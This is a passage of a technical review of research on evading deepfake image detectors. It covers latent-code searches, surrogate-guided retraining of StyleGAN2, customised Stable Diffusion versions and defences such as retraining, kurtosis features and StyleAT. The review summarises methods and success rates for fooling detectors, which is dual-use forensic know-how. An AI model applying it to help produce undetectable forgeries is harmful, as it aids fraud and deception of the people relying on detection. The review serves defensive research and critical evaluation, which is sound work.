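Meng and colleagues suggest that changing the skin works well because detectors rely on it. They examined 100 deepfakes with a method that highlights the areas that most influence CNNSpot's classification. The attributes that most often fell in those areas were roughly the ones that worked best in the attack.

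Another possible explanation is that skin and hair cover much of the picture, so changing them may remove more of the generator's traces. The highlighted areas can't show which explanation is right, because a large feature is more likely than an earring to fall inside them.

The results for Patch-forensics fit the second explanation. This detector examines small patches of the picture, so traces could survive in patches that a local edit barely changes. Changing all eight local attributes fooled it on only 69 percent of the StyleGAN faces. Adding hairstyle, hair colour and skin tone raised this to 100 percent. The other five detectors missed 97 to 100 percent of faces with only the local changes. So although skin tone was the most effective single attribute on average, most of the detectors could be fooled without it.

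Other experiments give conflicting results on how much colour matters. In the 2024 study by Li and colleagues, changing the colour part of the code worked much less often than changing facial features. Qiu and colleagues found that editing pale skin and hair colour worked better against face recognition than editing an open mouth or earrings. Face recognition systems do not check for a generator's traces, so colour's advantage there must have another cause. Changing a large area may give the search more ways to affect the score.

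A more direct test would use ordinary photo-editing software to apply the colour change from a successful AVA image to the original deepfake, changing the skin tone without re-creating the face. If the detector missed the recoloured deepfakes about as often as the AVA images, colour alone would explain the result, and developers could train the detector on faces with varied colours. If it still detected them, the cause would be re-creation, fine texture or some combination of these with colour. Meng and colleagues did not include this comparison, so the 91 percent success rate for pale skin does not establish that a change of content caused Xception to miss the deepfakes.

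### The limit on selecting faces

A forger can also leave the generator unchanged and select from its output. For example, the forger could make thousands of faces, run them through a public detector and keep the ones it misses, in the hope that they will also evade a second detector that the forger cannot test them on.

Suppose the first detector passes a share q of the generator's fakes, and the second misses a share m. The probability that the second detector misses a selected face is

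P(second misses | first passes) = P(both miss) / q ≤ m / q.

The inequality holds because the faces that both detectors miss are a subset of those that the second one misses.

If q is 2 percent and m is 0.1 percent, the limit is 5 percent. Out of 100,000 faces, the first detector passes 2,000 and the second misses 100. Even if all 100 are among the 2,000, the second detector catches at least 95 percent of the selected faces. If the detectors make independent mistakes, the second misses only about 2 of the 2,000, so selection doesn't help.

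The same argument applies to any way of selecting faces, including by expression or make-up. If the forger keeps one face in 50, the second detector's miss rate can rise at most fiftyfold. A stricter first detector allows a larger rise but forces the forger to generate more faces. Once q is as small as m, the formula no longer limits the miss rate.

The limit assumes that the forger draws the faces from the same distribution on which the analyst measured m. If the forger changes the prompt, the compression or the generator, the second detector's miss rate may differ from m. A forger who can submit faces to the second detector can also keep submitting them until it misses one, which takes 1,000 attempts on average if m is 0.1 percent.

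Guided search can exceed this limit because it creates faces instead of choosing among random ones. It can move a latent code towards combinations that random sampling would almost never produce, and the second detector may miss the resulting faces at a rate much higher than m. More generally, if an attack produces every set of images at most K times as often as the unaided generator does, the second detector's miss rate is at most K times m. K is at most 1/q for simple selection but has no such bound in general for guided search.

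A guided search can exceed the selection limit, but it does not always do so. In the 2021 experiment by Li and colleagues, Xception missed 7 percent of ordinary StyleGAN faces and EfficientNet missed 3 percent. Selecting only the faces that Xception missed could therefore have raised EfficientNet's miss rate to at most 43 percent (3/7). The guided search against Xception raised it to only 10 percent. For faces selected against EfficientNet and tested on Xception, the limit is above 100 percent, so it is not a useful comparison.

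AVA's search against Baidu used Baidu's own scores, so it did not depend on transfer from another detector. Baidu had caught 100 percent of the unedited StyleGAN faces, to the nearest percent. If its true miss rate was below 0.5 percent, a forger uploading random faces would need more than 200 attempts on average to get one past it. Meng and colleagues say that AVA also needs a large number of submissions but do not give a figure, so it may not take fewer submissions for a forger who can use any face. AVA mainly helps a forger who needs a particular face, because random generation would almost never produce that face.

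## Prompt-guided edits that evade detectors

AVA leaves the face generator unchanged and searches for latent codes that fool a detector. Abdullah, Cheruvu and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Recent Advances in Deepfake Image Detection*, change the generator. Their attacker starts with a synthetic face that a detector would catch and describes an edit in words, such as lipstick or a smile. The detector often classifies the edited face as real, although the attacker adds no noise to it. In the paper's opening example, an edit that adds lipstick to a synthetic face fools a detector. The edit also changes more than the lips, and the experiment doesn't show how much the lipstick contributed.

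### From a written prompt to an altered generator

The attack uses StyleCLIP, an editing program that combines two networks, StyleGAN2, which generates the face, and CLIP, which encodes the text. StyleCLIP compares a neutral description with a description of the face the user wants, then calculates which numbers in StyleGAN2's internal code to raise or lower.

This much is ordinary editing. To aim it at detectors, the attacker needs a surrogate. Abdullah and colleagues built three, each on a different vision foundation model, a large network that has already learned from many images and that others can adapt to new tasks. EfficientNet is small enough to run on a phone and learned from 14 million images, as did the larger ViT. CLIP-ResNet is the largest and learned from 400 million. The researchers trained each surrogate to separate real portraits from StyleGAN2 faces. All three reached an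 F1 score of about 98 percent. (F1 is an average of recall and precision, the share of flagged images that really are fake.)

The attack then adjusts StyleGAN2's weights, which determine how the network turns a code into pixels. For each picture, it looks for weights that reduce

L = γ · C + δ · P.

C is large when the surrogate classifies the new picture as fake. P protects image quality and is large when the new picture differs too much from the source, as measured by an object-recognition network. The constants γ and δ balance the two. The formula has no term to preserve the person's identity, because Abdullah and colleagues assume that the forger only needs a realistic face, such as for a fake profile.

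The attacker never submits anything to the real detector, so the attack works only if images that fool the surrogate also fool the real detector. Each picture took an average of 39 seconds and cost about one cent on a rented graphics processor.

### Losses for eight detectors

Abdullah and colleagues tested eight published detectors after retraining them on equal numbers of photographs from the Flickr-Faces-HQ collection and StyleGAN2 faces. They used 3,000 images for DCT, a simple frequency-based detector, and 16,000 for each of the others. Each detector had therefore learned to recognise the generator that the attacker would modify. They then attacked 1,000 other StyleGAN2 faces, choosing one of eight edits at random for each face. Four edits changed the expression, and the others added glasses or lipstick or changed the colour of the eyes or hair.

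The paper gives each loss as a percentage of the detector's original recall. The table converts these losses into the share of fakes each detector still caught. CNN-F is another name for CNNSpot, and UnivCLIP is another name for UnivFD.

| Detector | What it examines | No attack | EfficientNet surrogate | ViT surrogate | CLIP-ResNet surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCT | Frequency spectrum | 99.6% | 42.4% | 46.4% | 11.6% |
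| Gram-Net | Texture | 99.6% | 58.1% | 63.7% | 52.6% |
| MesoNet | Medium-scale detail | 99.5% | 54.9% | 65.0% | 23.8% |
| Resynthesis | Errors after rebuilding the picture | 98.7% | 54.7% | 61.8% | 25.7% |
| CNN-F | Traces learned by a conventional network | 97.1% | 58.2% | 65.8% | 28.3% |
| UnivCLIP | CLIP's image features | 92.2% | 88.0% | 87.9% | 80.7% |
| Patch-Forensics | Small patches | 91.3% | 65.4% | 79.0% | 53.9% |
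| DE-FAKE | CLIP's features of the image and a caption | 78.8% | 19.1% | 17.0% | 15.7% |

The CLIP-ResNet surrogate caused the largest loss for every detector, up to 88.35 percent for DCT. UnivCLIP lost the least, although its loss grew from about 5 to 12 percent when the surrogate also came from the CLIP family.

DE-FAKE was already a poor detector of these faces before the attack. Its precision at that point implies that it flagged about 27 percent of real photographs, so after the attack it flagged fakes less often than real photographs. Its drop in performance is also uncertain, because *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the results for DCT, CNN-F and Resynthesis but not those for DE-FAKE or Patch-Forensics.

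To check the quality of the attacked faces, Abdullah and colleagues made the same edits with the unmodified generator. A CLIP-based score of how well the pictures matched their prompts was 0.672 for these ordinary edits and 0.671 to 0.675 for the attacked ones. They also calculated the Kernel Inception Distance, which is close to zero when a recognition network extracts similar features from two sets of images. The distance between attacked and ordinary edits was 0.005 for ViT, 0.007 for EfficientNet and 0.017 for CLIP-ResNet.

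They interpret all three distances as showing no significant loss of quality, but elsewhere in the paper they cite a distance of 0.017 between another generator's images and real ones as evidence of lower quality. These distances aren't strictly comparable because they use different reference images. Still, the surrogate that fooled the detectors most often also moved the pictures furthest from ordinary edits.

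### What changes besides the content

The attack changes the generator's weights instead of adding a separate noise pattern to a finished picture. The new weights can change how the generator draws everything, including skin texture, edges and the regular patterns left by upsampling. In Böhme and Kirchner's terms, this is an integrated attack, and it can alter an image's statistics as well as its content.

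The "no attack" figures are for the source faces before any editing, so DCT's fall from 99.6 to 11.6 percent combines the effect of the requested edit with that of the altered weights. To separate them, a researcher would compare each attacked face with the same face edited by the unmodified generator using the same prompt. Abdullah and colleagues used these ordinary edits to check quality but did not report how many the detectors caught. If DCT would have caught 95 percent of them, the altered weights would account for about 83 of the 88 points lost. If it would have caught only 20 percent, most of the loss would come from ordinary editing.

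Several details suggest that the weights mattered more. The paper shows seven faces in both ordinary and attacked versions. In three pairs, Abdullah and colleagues found the versions too similar to point out any difference. In the other four, they noticed brighter or lighter skin, green eyes, fewer skin folds or more texture under the eyes. The prompts had instead asked for brown hair or a smile, which the ordinary edits were also meant to show.

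The attack also removed artefacts from the frequency spectra. Averaged over 1,000 pictures, the spectra of the source faces showed clear artefacts that were absent from those of real photographs and attacked faces. The surrogates had not used frequency measurements, so the attack removed these artefacts without being designed to target them. The paper doesn't show the spectrum of the ordinary edits, but they come from the unmodified StyleGAN2, which would be expected to leave its usual artefacts.

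There is also little reason to think a smile alone fooled these detectors. StyleGAN2 was trained on the same Flickr collection that supplied the real photographs, and Abdullah and colleagues used fakes generated with the greatest available variety, so smiles and glasses were probably about as common among the training fakes as among the real faces. A detector trained on such data would gain little by treating a smile as a sign of authenticity.

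If the ordinary edit is the right comparison, the attack nearly meets the semantic constraint, because both versions show a similar face with the requested smile. The attack then looks mostly like a trace attack built into the generator. The requested edit may still have helped, perhaps by giving the search a larger area to alter. Researchers could test this by altering the weights without requesting an edit. They could also report the success rate for each of the eight edits, since a large difference between the rates for lipstick and brown hair would suggest that content matters.

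Work on synthetic speech uses a similar method without changing what is said. *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) builds a detector into the training of a vocoder, the part of a speech synthesiser that produces the sound wave. The aim is speech that sounds much the same to a listener but gets a lower "fake" score.

Hao and Ying (2025), in *Fooling the Watchers*, changed the prompt instead of the generator's weights. Their program combined descriptions of a person with descriptions of lighting and texture, and used a detector's scores to favour combinations that had worked. With one generator, 51 of the first 100 portraits and 59 of the fourth 100 evaded PatchCraft, a detector that compares detailed and plain areas of a picture. That rise could be due to chance alone, and Hao and Ying did not test ordinary prompts for comparison. With a different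 generator, only 5 of the first 200 portraits evaded the same detector, so the choice of generator made far more difference than the search for better prompts.

### Customised generators

Detectors can also miss pictures that nobody designed to evade them. Abdullah and colleagues counted more than 3,000 versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly available diffusion model, that users had customised and shared online. Some users retrain all of the model's weights, while others use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of extra weights and can run on an ordinary gaming graphics card.

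For this experiment, the researchers retrained seven of the eight detectors, leaving out Patch-Forensics because it works only on faces. The real images included photographs, illustrations and digital art. The researchers generated the fakes with one version of Stable Diffusion, using the real images' captions as prompts, so both groups showed similar subjects.

The researchers then generated 1,000 pictures with each of 16 other versions, half of them made with LoRA. Users had made these versions to improve qualities such as brightness, sharpness or realism. The new pictures were similar in quality to the fakes used in training and matched their captions about as well. Even so, the detectors' recall fell by an average of 20 to 54 percent, depending on the detector.

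DCT lost the least recall on the LoRA versions, 20 percent, although it had been the weakest detector against the prompt-guided attack. UnivCLIP had resisted that attack best but lost 43 percent of its recall on the LoRA versions. The two experiments used different images, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but a detector that works well on images from unfamiliar generators can still be easy to attack.

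A possible explanation is that, in their frequency spectra, pictures from the customised versions had artefacts similar to those DCT had learned from the training fakes, whereas the attacked faces had lost theirs. Customising a generator also changes its weights or adds new ones, but the users did this to improve the pictures, not to fool a detector. This fits the idea that the attacked faces lost their artefacts because the surrogate guided the changes, rather than simply because the generator was changed.

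A forger can still try several customised generators and use one whose output a detector tends to miss. This requires no surrogate model and little technical skill.

Abdullah and colleagues combined two detectors, DCT and UnivCLIP, by flagging every picture that either one flagged. Average recall rose to 90 percent, from 71 percent for DCT alone. If the tests used equal numbers of real and fake images, the reported precision implies that false alarms also rose, from about 13 to 18 percent of real images. The gain in recall supports the modest version of Popescu and Farid's conjecture, since the two detectors measure different properties.

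*ViGText* (ALBarqawi, Nazzal and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results on customised generators. Its detector uses a vision-language model to write comments on different parts of an image, and a second network compares the comments with visual and frequency measurements of the same parts. The researchers tested the detector on the same 16 versions and on eight versions of the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5. They report that the average F1 score rose from 72 percent with earlier methods to 98 percent, so customising a generator does not defeat every detector.

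### Retraining against an attacker who responds

Abdullah and colleagues also tested whether detectors could learn to recognise the prompt-guided attack. They retrained the three most resistant detectors on real photographs and on faces attacked with the CLIP-ResNet surrogate. The attacker then retrained the surrogate on the same attacked faces and used it to make 1,000 new attacked faces. The table shows how much recall the detectors lost.

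| Detector | Original attack, before retraining | New attack, after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Gram-Net | 47% | 3% |
| UnivCLIP | 12% | 1% |
| Patch-Forensics | 41% | 16% |

On a test set of real photographs and attacked faces, the retrained detectors and surrogate all had F1 scores of at least 94.6 percent, so they had not started to flag every image.

AVA's designers got the opposite result, with their retrained detector catching none of the new images once the attack had adapted. The most likely reason is that AVA's attacker could calculate edits from the retrained detector itself, while the attacker in Abdullah and colleagues' tests could only guess at the detector's behaviour through a surrogate. Retraining may therefore work well against forgers without access to the new detector but fail against those with it.

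The new attack seems to have been no weaker than the first in general. In Shahjahan and colleagues' retest, a detector trained on neither batch was 75 percent accurate on the new images and 79 percent accurate on the earlier ones. However, Abdullah and colleagues did not report how often the new attack fooled its own surrogate or the original detectors.

This attacker responded only once, and the response favored the defenders because the surrogate used the same foundation model as before and learned from the same attacked faces as the detectors. A forger could instead combine several surrogates, as Eddoubi and colleagues did with pixel noise, or switch to a different generator. Abdullah and colleagues call retraining a temporary measure and warn that attackers could still defeat the detectors in other ways.

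### CapsFake and the attackers it faced

A stronger foundation model protected a detector without retraining on attacked images. Abdullah and colleagues built a detector, UnivConv2B, on a version of CLIP trained on two billion image-caption pairs. It caught 97.6 percent of unattacked fakes, and attacks using any of the three surrogates reduced that recall by at most 0.41 percent.

No surrogate used the same foundation model as UnivConv2B, because the foundation model and StyleCLIP needed incompatible versions of the same software. A forger could probably solve that problem, and the foundation model is public. The result therefore shows that attacks from weaker models transferred poorly, but not what an attacker with an equally strong model could do.

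Nguyen, Khan and Khalil (2025) report even higher recall for *CapsFake*, a detector designed to find edits made to real photographs by giving written instructions to an editing program. It combines visual features, an automatically written caption and frequency measurements in a capsule network, which groups measurements into short lists of numbers and gives more weight to those that agree with one another. CapsFake caught 99.7 percent of the prompt-guided face edits made with the CLIP-ResNet surrogate, 99.9 percent of those made with EfficientNet and 100 percent of those made with ViT.

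These attackers had not adapted to CapsFake. They used the same three surrogates as in the 2024 study, none of which imitated CapsFake's combination of images, captions and frequencies. CapsFake also takes its visual features from the same foundation model as UnivConv2B, which had already resisted all three surrogates. The capsule network, captions and frequency measurements can therefore explain a gain of at most two or three percentage points over UnivConv2B. Even that gain is uncertain, because Nguyen and colleagues report recall for this test but not false alarms.

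Nguyen and colleagues tested CapsFake against attackers with full access to it, but those attackers used pixel noise. On a collection of edited photographs, CapsFake caught every fake both before the attack and after a one-step attack that changed pixel values by about one grey level. After an attack with repeated steps, it caught 97 percent. A repeated attack should normally do at least as much damage as a one-step attack, but it did less to four of the five other detectors tested. The repeated attack was probably badly tuned, so the 97 percent may overstate CapsFake's security.

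UnivConv2B did much worse in the same experiment, with its recall falling from 95 to 15 percent under the one-step attack, even though prompt-guided edits had barely affected it in the 2024 study. The two tests used different images and training data, but they show why a detector that resists attacks transferred from a surrogate may still not be secure against someone who has the detector itself.

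ALBarqawi and colleagues came closer to the missing experiment when they tested ViGText against an attacker who knew the detector's training data and how it combined written comments with the image. The attacker built a surrogate of ViGText, with accuracy, precision and recall all above 95 percent, and retrained StyleGAN2 to fool the surrogate. ViGText's performance fell by less than 4 percent.

The attacker had adapted to ViGText's design but still had to develop the attack on an imitation of the detector and rely on it working against the real one. The attacker also did not try to steer the vision-language model's comments. ALBarqawi and colleagues note that attacking the image and the comments together would require full access to both the image generator and the vision-language model. They left that attack for future work because it is complex and needs a lot of computation.

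## Rebuilding detectors to ignore content

Retraining a detector on attacked images works until the attacker adapts, and Serrano and colleagues found that it can also make a detector worse on unfamiliar collections. In June 2026, Shahjahan and colleagues tried a different defense against Abdullah and colleagues' prompt-guided attack. They rebuilt six detectors to rely less on what a picture shows and more on content-agnostic features, which are fine statistical details that depend on how the image was made. They did not train on any attacked images. The reported gains are large, but some of the comparisons measure something other than resistance to the attack.

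### A test of seven newer detectors

Shahjahan and colleagues first tested seven detectors from 2024 and 2025, using the versions their developers released. The table gives each detector's accuracy and its average precision, which measures how well its scores rank fakes above real images, whatever the threshold. If half the images are fake, guessing gives an average precision of about 0.5.

| Detector | Accuracy | Average precision |
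|---|---|---|
| D³ | 81.9% | 0.909 |
| SPAI | 66.0% | 0.678 |
| CO-SPY | 61.8% | 0.679 |
| Upsampling | 54.8% | 0.569 |
| ManifoldBias | 50.0% | 0.706 |
| FIRE | 50.0% | 0.548 |
| Directionality | 48.7% | 0.485 |

These figures measure performance on images that had not been attacked, although Shahjahan and colleagues present them as performance under attack. The test images came from what Abdullah and colleagues call the "surrogate StyleCLIP dataset", a set of ordinary Flickr portraits and ordinary StyleGAN2 faces that they collected to train the attacker's surrogates.

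The reported drops in accuracy therefore compare one kind of unattacked picture with another. FIRE fell from 100 percent on ImageNet, which contains varied objects and animals, to 50 percent on these faces. It looks for errors that diffusion models make when they rebuild a picture, but StyleGAN2 is a GAN, not a diffusion model. Some detectors may also have used an unsuitable threshold. For example, ManifoldBias classified only half the images correctly, but its average precision of 0.706 shows that it ranked them better than chance.

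Detectors are often inaccurate on unfamiliar images. *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box* (2026) tested 16 detection methods, without retraining them, on 2.6 million images from 291 generators. The best method was 75.0 percent accurate and the worst 37.5 percent. Accuracy depended more on how well the training data matched the test data than on the detector's design.

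D³ is the only one of the seven detectors that Shahjahan and colleagues also tested on attacked faces, so the experiment doesn't show how the attack affects the other six. D³ was 80.8 percent accurate on a second set of unattacked images and 78.8, 81.3 and 85.9 percent accurate on faces attacked with the three surrogates. The attack therefore explains little of its poor performance. D³ uses the same version of CLIP as UnivCLIP, which resisted the attack best in 2024.

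### Shuffled patches and noise residuals

The first change to D³ affects how the picture is arranged. The original detector already gives CLIP two versions of each image, one intact and one cut into square patches and shuffled. Shuffling may put an eye beside the chin, but it preserves the texture inside each patch, so the detector can learn from details that don't depend on the whole face.

Shahjahan and colleagues also rotated the patches at random. Photographs have different statistics along rows and columns, and rotation makes the detector less likely to rely on that difference. Rotation didn't improve accuracy in their tests, but they kept it as a precaution.

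The second change adds a noise residual like the one analysts use to find a camera's sensor fingerprint. The denoising filter here is a neural network trained only on noisy pictures, without clean versions.

Abdullah and colleagues had already tried using residuals in 2024 to recognise pictures from customised generators. They added frequency measurements of the residual to the DCT detector. Its average loss of recall fell from 19.7 to 14.3 percent on generators whose users had retrained all the weights, but only from 19.7 to 19.2 percent on the LoRA versions.

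A residual is only partly independent of content, because denoising leaves traces of the scene in it. It is also unclear how much of the residual the rebuilt D³ uses. The published equations average it over the whole picture, leaving one number for each of the three colour channels, but another passage describes extracting CLIP features from it. Averaging would preserve very little information, because positive and negative noise largely cancel.

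### Kurtosis

The third change adds four statistics, called moments, that describe the distribution of a set of numbers. The mean is their average, the variance measures their spread and the skewness measures their asymmetry. Kurtosis measures how much of the spread comes from rare, extreme values:

kurtosis = mean of (x − μ)⁴ / σ⁴,

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation.

Suppose nine frequency coefficients are −1 and nine are 1. Their mean and skewness are 0, and their variance and kurtosis are 1. If sixteen coefficients are instead 0, one is −3 and one is 3, the mean, variance and skewness are the same, but the kurtosis is 9. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

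Shahjahan and colleagues argue that the noise in real photographs is close to normally distributed, while a GAN's upsampling adds a few very large coefficients. The attack can make the mean and variance look realistic without removing these outliers, because its objective doesn't include kurtosis. In a simple version of their model, one coefficient in a thousand comes from a normal distribution with ten times the standard deviation of the rest. This raises the variance by only about 10 percent but increases the kurtosis from 3 to about 27.

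Their measurements fit this explanation. The kurtosis of the high-frequency coefficients ranged from 3.04 to 3.31 in seven real photographs and from 5.78 to 19.35 in seven attacked faces. Average kurtosis was 3.17 across 741 real photographs and 22.4 across 925 fakes. However, these averages include only images that one of the rebuilt detectors had classified correctly, and the fakes it missed may have had kurtosis closer to that of real photographs.

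This is consistent with the earlier finding that attacked faces have no clear artefacts in their average frequency spectrum. An average over 1,000 pictures shows artefacts that recur at the same frequencies, but large coefficients whose frequencies vary from picture to picture would mostly average out.

In D³, though, kurtosis may not have contributed anything. The rebuilt detector reduces each of its three inputs (the intact picture, the shuffled picture and the residual) to 256 numbers. According to the published description, it then applies a DCT across the three inputs and calculates the moments. It therefore appears to calculate four moments, including kurtosis, from just three numbers for each of the 256 features. That would give 1,024 values, which matches the output size in the paper.

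But the kurtosis of any three numbers is 1.5, unless all three are equal. For 0, 1 and 5, the deviations from the mean are −2, −1 and 3. The average of their fourth powers is 98/3 and the variance is 14/3, so the kurtosis is (98/3) / (14/3)² = 1.5. If the code follows the description, this measurement is the same for practically every image and can't help separate real images from fake ones.

### How much the rebuilt D³ improved

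The table compares the original and rebuilt versions of D³. The last row uses the images that Abdullah and colleagues made after retraining their CLIP-ResNet surrogate.

| Test images | Attacked? | Original D³ | Rebuilt D³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for training the surrogates | No | 81.9% | 97.15% |
| EfficientNet surrogate | Yes | 85.9% | 94.8% |
| ViT surrogate | Yes | 81.3% | 92.85% |
| CLIP-ResNet surrogate | Yes | 78.8% | 91.2% |
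| Retrained CLIP-ResNet surrogate | Yes | 75.2% | 92.3% |

The headline improvement in accuracy, from 81.9 to 97.15 percent, is on unattacked images. Accuracy also rose by 9 to 17 percentage points on each of the four attacked sets. But the rebuilt detector's average accuracy on those sets is 4.4 points lower than on the unattacked set, while the original detector's was only 1.6 points lower. The redesign made D³ better at recognising these faces in general, but did not make it less sensitive to the attack.

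The two versions also had different training data. Shahjahan and colleagues trained the rebuilt detector on 36,000 images drawn equally from nine sources, eight of them generators in a public collection and the ninth Abdullah and colleagues' unattacked StyleCLIP training set. About 4,000 of the images would therefore have been Flickr portraits or StyleGAN2 faces, the same kinds of images as in the test. They did not retrain the original D³ on these images.

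UnivCLIP's results suggest what retraining alone might achieve. UnivCLIP uses the same CLIP model as D³ with a simple classifier on top, and Abdullah and colleagues retrained it on 16,000 StyleCLIP images. Its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 6 percent of real portraits. On equal numbers of real and attacked images, it would have been about 91 percent accurate against the EfficientNet and ViT surrogates and 87 percent against CLIP-ResNet. The rebuilt D³ was only two to four points better. By the same calculation, UnivConv2B, which uses a stronger foundation model, would have been about 98 percent accurate against all three.

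These comparisons are rough because the detectors had different amounts of training data. A fair test would retrain the original D³ on the same 36,000 images used to train the rebuilt version.

Shahjahan and colleagues report accuracy for versions of D³ with fewer moments. The version with only the mean scored 85.3 percent on the unattacked test set. Adding variance gave 79.0 percent, adding skewness gave 79.6 percent, and the version with kurtosis scored 97.15 percent. They conclude that the improvement comes from kurtosis rather than the number of measurements.

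The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of kurtosis, however, because the complete detector, which scored 97.15 percent, also used the noise residual. Shahjahan and colleagues say they made no such comparisons after adding the residual, so the simpler versions apparently lacked it. Training the complete detector took more than two weeks, and they estimated that separating the effects of the residual and the moments would take another six to eight weeks. If the simpler versions were trained on the same images as the complete detector, their low scores would suggest that the data alone did not produce the improvement, but the paper doesn't specify which images those versions used.

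The rebuilt D³ did work well after ordinary processing. On the unattacked set, its average precision was 0.979 after JPEG compression at quality 75 and 0.983 after a simulated screenshot. Cropping each picture to its central 80 percent lowered it to 0.947.

### Fairer evidence from five older detectors

Shahjahan and colleagues also rebuilt five of the eight detectors from the 2024 study. The tests of these five are more informative, because both versions of each detector were trained on the StyleCLIP training set and the test fakes had been attacked. The main addition was the four moments, which the rebuilt detectors calculate from the picture's frequencies or, in Resynthesis, from the frequencies of its reconstruction errors. None of the five uses the new noise residual.

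The table gives the loss of recall as a percentage of each detector's recall before the attack. For DE-FAKE and Patch-Forensics, the recall before the attack comes from Shahjahan and colleagues' own tests, because they could not reproduce the published figures.

| Detector | EfficientNet: original → rebuilt | ViT: original → rebuilt | CLIP-ResNet: original → rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCT | 57% → 28% | 53% → 17% | 88% → 10% |
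| DE-FAKE | 27% → 4% | 29% → 8% | 40% → 12% |
| CNN-F | 40% → 15% | 32% → 11% | 71% → 15% |
| Resynthesis | 45% → 23% | 37% → 16% | 74% → 25% |
| Patch-Forensics | 43% → 31% | 34% → 23% | 73% → 59% |

The largest reduction was for DCT against the CLIP-ResNet surrogate, from 88.35 to 9.8 percent. The rebuilt DCT is still more vulnerable to the EfficientNet surrogate, which reduces its recall by 28 percent.

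The paper doesn't give the rebuilt detectors' recall before the attack or their false-positive rates. Both matter, because a detector that flagged every picture would lose no recall. A 9.8 percent loss would leave the rebuilt DCT detector catching about 89 percent of fakes if it had caught 99 percent before the attack, but only about 63 percent if it had caught 70 percent.

The rebuilt Resynthesis detector may raise more false alarms than the original. The kurtosis measurements covered all 741 real photographs that the rebuilt detector classified correctly, but Abdullah and colleagues' test sets each contain at least 1,000 real photographs. If Shahjahan and colleagues used one of these sets in full, the rebuilt detector wrongly flagged at least 26 percent of the real photographs, compared with about 1 percent for the original.

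The results suggest that frequency statistics help, but they don't show that ignoring content helps. Patch-Forensics already examined small patches, which contain little of the scene, and its rebuilt version also shuffled them, but it lost more recall than any other rebuilt detector. DCT originally measured only frequencies, yet it was the weakest against the 2024 attack. UnivCLIP, whose features are closely tied to content, was among the strongest.

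ALBarqawi and colleagues did the opposite with ViGText, which adds written comments about the picture. They also trained it on unattacked StyleCLIP fakes and report that it resists the attack. A detector can apparently resist the attack whether it uses more or less information about content.

This makes sense if the attack works mainly by changing traces. What helps then is measuring a trace that the attack left behind.

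### An attacker who knows the new measurements

Rebuilding detectors to ignore content resembles how analysts responded to earlier attacks on contrast and JPEG detectors. They turned to richer statistics, such as counts of pixel pairs, and attackers then accounted for some of those statistics in their own calculations.

Kurtosis can be calculated from an ordinary histogram of one group of coefficients, so it doesn't measure how coefficients depend on one another. In this respect it is closer to the early histogram detectors than to the co-occurrence matrix. Shahjahan and colleagues call it a fourth-order statistic because it uses fourth powers, whereas a second-order statistic in the contrast work describes two pixels together. The higher order therefore doesn't imply that kurtosis is harder to forge than pixel pairs.

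A forger who matches the whole histogram also matches its kurtosis. *Evasion Attack on Deepfake Detection via DCT Trace Manipulation* (Guarnera, Guarnera and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that adjusts a deepfake's DCT coefficients to match the average histograms of real images. Nobody has reported testing it on the rebuilt detectors. It might not match the statistics they use, because they calculate them over particular patches and frequency bands.

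Shahjahan and colleagues tried one attack on the new measurements. They changed the generator's objective so that the kurtosis of its images approached that of real photographs in each frequency band. This reduced the rebuilt DCT detector's recall by about 30 percent, similar to the 28 percent loss from the existing EfficientNet attack. Matching kurtosis alone therefore doesn't seem to defeat the detector completely.

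They call this experiment preliminary and report no measure of image quality. The attacker also had only one statistic to match. A more demanding test would use a copy of the rebuilt detector as the surrogate, so the attacker could respond to all its measurements. They report no adaptive attack on the rebuilt D³.

The redesign also helped little against pixel noise. On RAID, Eddoubi and colleagues' collection of attacked images, the average precision of D³ rose only from 0.857 to 0.873. Shahjahan and colleagues left RAID out of their main tests because its images are lower quality, with a Kernel Inception Distance of 0.026 from real images, compared with 0.008 in the 2024 study. However, the 0.008 figure is for unattacked Stable Diffusion pictures, so it doesn't show that the prompt-guided attack damages images less.

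### Training face recognition on edited faces

Developers can train a system on changes in content instead of designing it to ignore content. Shapira and colleagues did this for face recognition in September 2026 with their training method, StyleAT. A face recognition system has to notice content, since a person's identity is part of what a picture shows. StyleAT is meant to help the system recognise the same person after a change of age, expression or pose.

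The BoundStyle attack changes a photograph's latent code in StyleGAN3 to lower the recognition system's similarity score between the face and another photograph of the same person. The parameter β limits the size of the change and so controls the strength of the edit. The full attack takes 30 steps, but StyleAT uses a three-step version to keep the computation for training manageable. Each round of training also includes unedited faces and edited faces with added pixel noise.

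In the main tests, the attacker had full access to the retrained system. ResNet, a recognition system, was tested on 216 pairs from a public collection, and the table gives the share of same-person pairs it matched correctly. The table also gives results for 181 people, who judged pairs from this collection and a second one.

| Strength of edit (β) | People | ResNet without StyleAT | ResNet with StyleAT |
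|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | about 85% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| 1 | 65% | 93.5% | 97.7% |
| 1.5 | 57% | 83.8% | 91.7% |
| 2 | 48% | 70.8% | 84.3% |
| 3 | 33% | 39.5% | 50.7% |

StyleAT helped at every strength without making the system worse on unedited faces. On the second collection, which had 156 pairs, the improvement at a strength of 3 was less than one percentage point.

The human results make the attack harder to interpret. Even without StyleAT, the system recognised edited faces more often than people did. At the highest strength, people judged that the two pictures showed different people two thirds of the time. Many of these edits may have changed the apparent identity, so a recognition system that rejected them would not clearly be wrong. Shapira and colleagues treat the strongest edits as a stress test rather than a realistic attack.

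The experiments also show how much an attacker gains by adapting. Before StyleAT, a second recognition system, RepVGG, matched 38 percent of pairs under the strongest version of DiffPrivate, an attack that StyleAT did not use in training. After StyleAT, it matched 88.9 percent when the attacker had designed the edits for the old system, but only 50 percent when the attacker had access to the new one, a loss of about three quarters of the improvement. In most tests of Shahjahan and colleagues' rebuilt detectors, the attacker also targeted something other than the new system, which is easier for the defender.

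Shapira and colleagues argue that a deepfake detector can only be an additional defence against these edited faces, even though the faces are synthetic. A detector can flag an edited picture, but the recognition system still has to identify the face. Detectors also often fail on images from unfamiliar generators, and an attacker with full access to a detector can evade it. The researchers did not test any detectors themselves.

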